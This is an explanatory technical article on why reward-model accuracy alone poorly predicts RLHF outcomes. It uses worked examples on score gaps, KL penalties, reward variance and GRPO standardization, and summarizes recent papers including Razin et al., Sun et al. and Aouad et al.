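Developers usually grade a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs it puts in the right order. A perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model can still lead to a poor policy or very slow improvement.

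### What accuracy measures

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a pair of outputs as correct when the difference between the model's two scores has the same sign as the difference between the true rewards, regardless of size. A reward model is therefore perfectly accurate on a prompt exactly when its scores are a strictly increasing transform of the true rewards. Each comparison involves only one prompt, so the transform can differ from prompt to prompt.

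Suppose outputs A, B and C have true rewards 0, 1 and 2, and a developer trains on a reward model's scores with β = 1. The last column below gives the average true reward minus the KL divergence. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou et al., 2025) evaluates trained policies by the same measure.

| Reward model's scores | Pairs in the right order | Best policy (A, B, C) | True reward minus KL |
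|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) | 3 of 3 | (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) | 0.77 |
| (0, 1, 1.41) | 3 of 3 | (0.328, 0.446, 0.225) | 0.73 |
| (0, 1, 4) | 3 of 3 | (0.087, 0.119, 0.794) | 0.34 |
| (0.1, 0, 2) | 2 of 3 | (0.390, 0.176, 0.434) | 0.67 |
| No training | – | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) | 0.50 |

The squared scores order every pair correctly, but training on them gives a worse result than no training because the policy moves too far from π₀. The model that reverses A and B does almost twice as well. Raising β to 2.10 recovers most of the loss from squaring and brings the result up to 0.74.

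Even with β tuned, the more accurate reward model can produce a policy with a lower average true reward. The scores (0, 1, 1.01) order every pair correctly, while (0, 0, 1) tie A and B. When β is adjusted so that both policies have a divergence of 0.297, the average true reward is 0.975 for the first model and 0.987 for the second. The first model scores B and C almost equally, so training puts most of the added probability on B.

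Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF can fall short of the best policy, even with unlimited data, if the reward model cannot represent the true reward. Their analysis treats two rewards as equivalent only if they differ by a constant, which is a much stricter condition than ranking outputs in the same order.

### Where the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to be right only up to an increasing transform. This requires more than ordinary accuracy because the model must also correctly order outputs to different prompts, so that one increasing function relates the learned reward to the true reward everywhere. They apply the claim to methods that sample outputs and select among them, and to contextual bandits, where a system chooses one action for each situation. The claim holds in these settings as long as the goal is to find the single best action. It fails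 under a KL penalty, which makes a stochastic policy optimal and makes that policy depend on the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

Their experiments used each trained reward model to pick the best of 500 outputs, which depends only on how the model ranks them. They trained classifiers to predict, for each output separately, whether annotators would prefer it to the output it was paired with, and used the log-odds of that prediction as the reward. They compared these classifiers with Bradley–Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, using an existing reward model in place of human annotators. The classifiers generally did better, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

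Sun and colleagues chose best-of-500 partly because training a separate language model with PPO for every run would have taken too much compute. Best-of-500 uses only the ranking, so the results don't test the two methods' scales.

In the example, the classifier's scale is nearly harmless. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and the pairs come from π₀, the shares of comparisons that A, B and C win are the earlier preference probabilities of 39, 62 and 80 percent. The gaps between the log-odds of these shares are 0.91 and 0.90, so training on the log-odds is almost the same as keeping the original rewards and setting β to 1.1. With true rewards of (0, 1, 4), the gaps shrink from 1 and 3 to 0.86 and 2.13. Because the upper gap shrinks proportionally more than the lower one, no change in β fully corrects this.

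### The same end point by different paths

If the objective has no penalty, always producing C, the highest-ranked output, is the best policy under every increasing transform, and long enough training should reach it. A real run stops before then, and the gaps between rewards influence which policy it ends with because each update weights outputs by their rewards.

Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, make outputs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. In an idealized version that runs in continuous time, the log-probability of each output changes at the rate

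d ln π(y) / dt = r(y) − average reward under π.

The average is the same for every output, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. After time t the policy is

π_t(y) = π₀(y) exp(t r(y)) / Z,

which is the tilted policy with β = 1/t. Stopping this kind of run early therefore has the same effect as a KL penalty, and a nonlinear transform changes the result in the same way. The probability of C reaches 99 percent at t = 5.7 with the original rewards, at 2.0 with their squares and at 13.7 with their square roots.

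This update rule is called the natural policy gradient. Razin and colleagues consider it impractical for large language models, because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. Ordinary policy gradient multiplies the push on each output by the output's current probability. For a policy that stores one adjustable number (a logit) per output and converts these numbers to probabilities with a softmax, the logits of A, B and C start to change at these rates:

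| Rewards | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0, 1, 2) | −0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Squared (0, 1, 4) | −0.42 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Root (0, 1, 1.41) | −0.26 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

On the original scale, B and C get the same push even though C is better, because C is rarer. Squaring the rewards makes C's push 3.7 times B's.

### Small reward variance slows training

Razin and colleagues prove a limit on how fast policy gradient can improve a language model. Let V be the variance of the reward among a prompt's outputs under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

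V^(−1/3).

The limit holds with or without a KL penalty, and it applies to the true reward as well as to the reward used for training. The proof has two parts:

1. A language model turns logits into probabilities with a softmax, and for such policies a small reward variance implies a small gradient.
2. The higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training starts.

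Training can take longer than this minimum time. Without a penalty, dividing the example's rewards by 100 makes ordinary policy gradient take exactly 100 times as long to follow the same path. The variance falls by a factor of 10,000, which raises the minimum only about 22-fold.

Variance depends on the gaps between rewards, which don't affect accuracy, so a reward model can be very high in one and very low in the other. For policies with one logit per output, Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount. If the KL penalty is weak, another model can do it quickly while ordering almost every pair wrongly. This model gives one good output a much higher score than the rest, which it ranks in reverse order. With n outputs, it gets at most 2/n of the pairs right, or 0.0002 percent for a million outputs. The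 time it needs is at most proportional to the inverse of the good output's starting probability, so the method still fails in practice if the policy almost never produces that output. At almost every level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful.

To test the theory, the researchers used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained five reward models on preferences derived from them. The five differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy they would later train. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half the prompts, which preserves the ranking of outputs to each prompt but lowers the variance. The policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained with RLOO, which compared the rewards of two outputs to the same prompt.

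| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

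Training on the shrunken ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. During the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The average of variance and accuracy (measured on both kinds of outputs) predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

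These correlations come from only six reward models. In two repetitions with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the correlations between variance and the increase in true reward were 0.41 and 0.26. The advantage of the less accurate reward models also shrank as training continued. The true reward of policies trained with them leveled off sooner and sometimes fell, and those policies needed more KL divergence to reach a given true reward.

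The shrunken ArmoRM multiplies the scores on half the prompts by 0.001. This is a positive affine change for each prompt, so the experiment doesn't test curved transforms. At a fixed β, the scaling makes the KL penalty a thousand times heavier relative to the reward on those prompts, so even the optimal policy stays close to the reference policy there. The experiment therefore combines slower training with a different optimum.

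Before training, Razin and colleagues divided each model's scores by their standard deviation across 5,000 outputs to 500 prompts. This standard deviation includes differences in average score between prompts, which a Bradley–Terry fit leaves arbitrary and RLOO ignores. Dividing by it leaves a model that has large differences between prompts with smaller gaps within each prompt. When the researchers divided by the square root of the average within-prompt variance instead, the pattern persisted. But this division gives every model the same V, so the theorem's minimum time no longer distinguishes them. Perhaps the spread of variance across prompts matters too, since the shrunken ArmoRM gets nearly all of its variance from half of the prompts.

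The same reward model can also separate one policy's outputs well and another's poorly. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the best reward model depended on the language model being trained. The reward model with the highest variance for every policy also had the lowest benchmark accuracy. Training with it produced the largest increase in its own score, but not the largest increase in the true reward.

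### What standardizing a group of outputs removes

GRPO standardizes rewards within each prompt's group of outputs, which removes any positive affine change to that prompt's scores. The shrunken ArmoRM would therefore give practically the same standardized rewards as the original.

Nonlinear transforms survive this step. Suppose a group of four outputs contains A twice, B once and C once:

| Rewards | Each A | B | C |
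|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0, 1, 2) | −0.90 | 0.30 | 1.51 |
| Squared (0, 1, 4) | −0.76 | −0.15 | 1.68 |
| Root (0, 1, 1.41) | −0.97 | 0.64 | 1.31 |

B's value is positive on the original scale, so this group's update reinforces B. Squaring makes that value negative, so the update discourages B instead.

Some of these differences disappear in small groups. If a group contains only two distinct scores, they standardize to the same values under every increasing transform, just as two-valued rewards did earlier. Only 22 percent of groups of four drawn from π₀ contain all three outputs, so the transform makes no difference in the rest. In groups of two, the standardized values are always 1 and −1 unless the scores tie, so the update depends only on their order. Larger groups scored by a real reward model usually contain many distinct scores, and the gaps between them then affect nearly every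 update.

Standardization also causes a problem on prompts where all the outputs are about equally good. The differences between their scores may be mostly reward-model error, and dividing by a small standard deviation makes them as large as real differences on other prompts. Razin and colleagues warn of a similar problem with multiplying rewards by a large constant to raise their variance. When the true gradient is small, an estimate from a few samples is mostly noise, and the multiplication enlarges that noise too. In their preliminary tests, rescaling the rewards did not change the trends. One likely reason is that their optimizer, Adam, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, which cancels much of a uniform rescaling.

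### Do more accurate reward models produce better policies?

*RewardBench 2* (2025), which tests reward-model accuracy across several domains, reports that its scores predict performance in best-of-n sampling well. For RLHF, it calls high accuracy a prerequisite but "not sufficient", and recommends that developers adapt the top model's training recipe to their own setup instead of using that model directly.

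*R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which are language models that write out a judgment of the outputs. They had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, and each supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter model. The training reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following.

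That collapse can't be confidently attributed to the scale of the rewards, because RRM-32B may have misordered the unusual outputs that its policy learned to write. A benchmark checks only a limited set of pairs. In the Pythia experiment, the reward model trained on none of the policy's outputs had the highest UltraFeedback accuracy of the five learned models but the lowest accuracy on the policy's own outputs. A benchmark score can therefore be misleading about order, and it doesn't measure the gaps between rewards.

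Experiments do not always show a contrast between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares how three benchmarks rank reward models with how those models rank after best-of-n sampling and after PPO. The rank correlations for its own benchmark were 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, while those for the other two ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, which would be too few to distinguish such correlations from chance. Even so, benchmark accuracy did not appear to predict best-of-n results better than PPO results.

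### The same growth with best-of-n and tilting

The strongest evidence that the gaps may matter little comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They ask how much true reward a developer can gain from M pairwise comparisons and a KL budget of K. In their model, the true rewards of outputs are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all outputs is relevant to a given prompt. No policy can then gain more than

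σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The limit from K is the earlier √(2 KL) bound for normal rewards. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The highest of 2pM normal rewards is, on average, at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above the mean.

A policy can come close to this bound using only the order. It draws about e^K of the relevant outputs that appear in the comparisons and keeps the highest-ranked one. As the data and the budget grow, its gain grows at the same rate as the bound, up to a constant factor. Ordinary best-of-n behaves similarly. If rewards are close to normal and n = 8,192, its KL divergence is about 8.0 and its best draw averages about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, while no policy at that divergence can average more than about 4.0. Knowing the gaps between rewards can therefore add only about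 5 percent at this budget.

In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true rewards and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of its preferences. They scored 8,192 outputs for each of 128 new prompts. They then optimized each small model's scores by best-of-n and by tilting, and recorded the highest true reward each method reached at any optimization strength.

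The peak gain grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M) under both methods. With the smallest reward models and error-free labels, this curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation under best-of-n and 99.1 percent under tilting. In the four other settings, which used larger models or noisy labels, the percentages for the two methods differed by at most one point. A curve proportional to ln M fitted almost as well in several settings, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the similarity between the methods.

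This similarity means that a method that uses only the order and one that also uses the gaps benefit from extra data in much the same way, but not that they are interchangeable. Aouad and colleagues fitted a separate height and slope for each method, so a good fit for both does not imply equal gains. They also chose the best β for every reward model, which removes any effect of the scores' scale, and they tilted only the original Bradley–Terry scores. Squaring those scores would have left every best-of-n result unchanged but could have changed the tilted results.

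The researchers also did the tilting without training, by reweighting the 8,192 outputs already sampled from the reference policy. This caps the divergence from that pool at ln 8,192, or about 9.0. A trained policy can learn to produce outputs that such a pool would almost never contain, and slow or noisy gradients can keep it from reaching the tilted policy.
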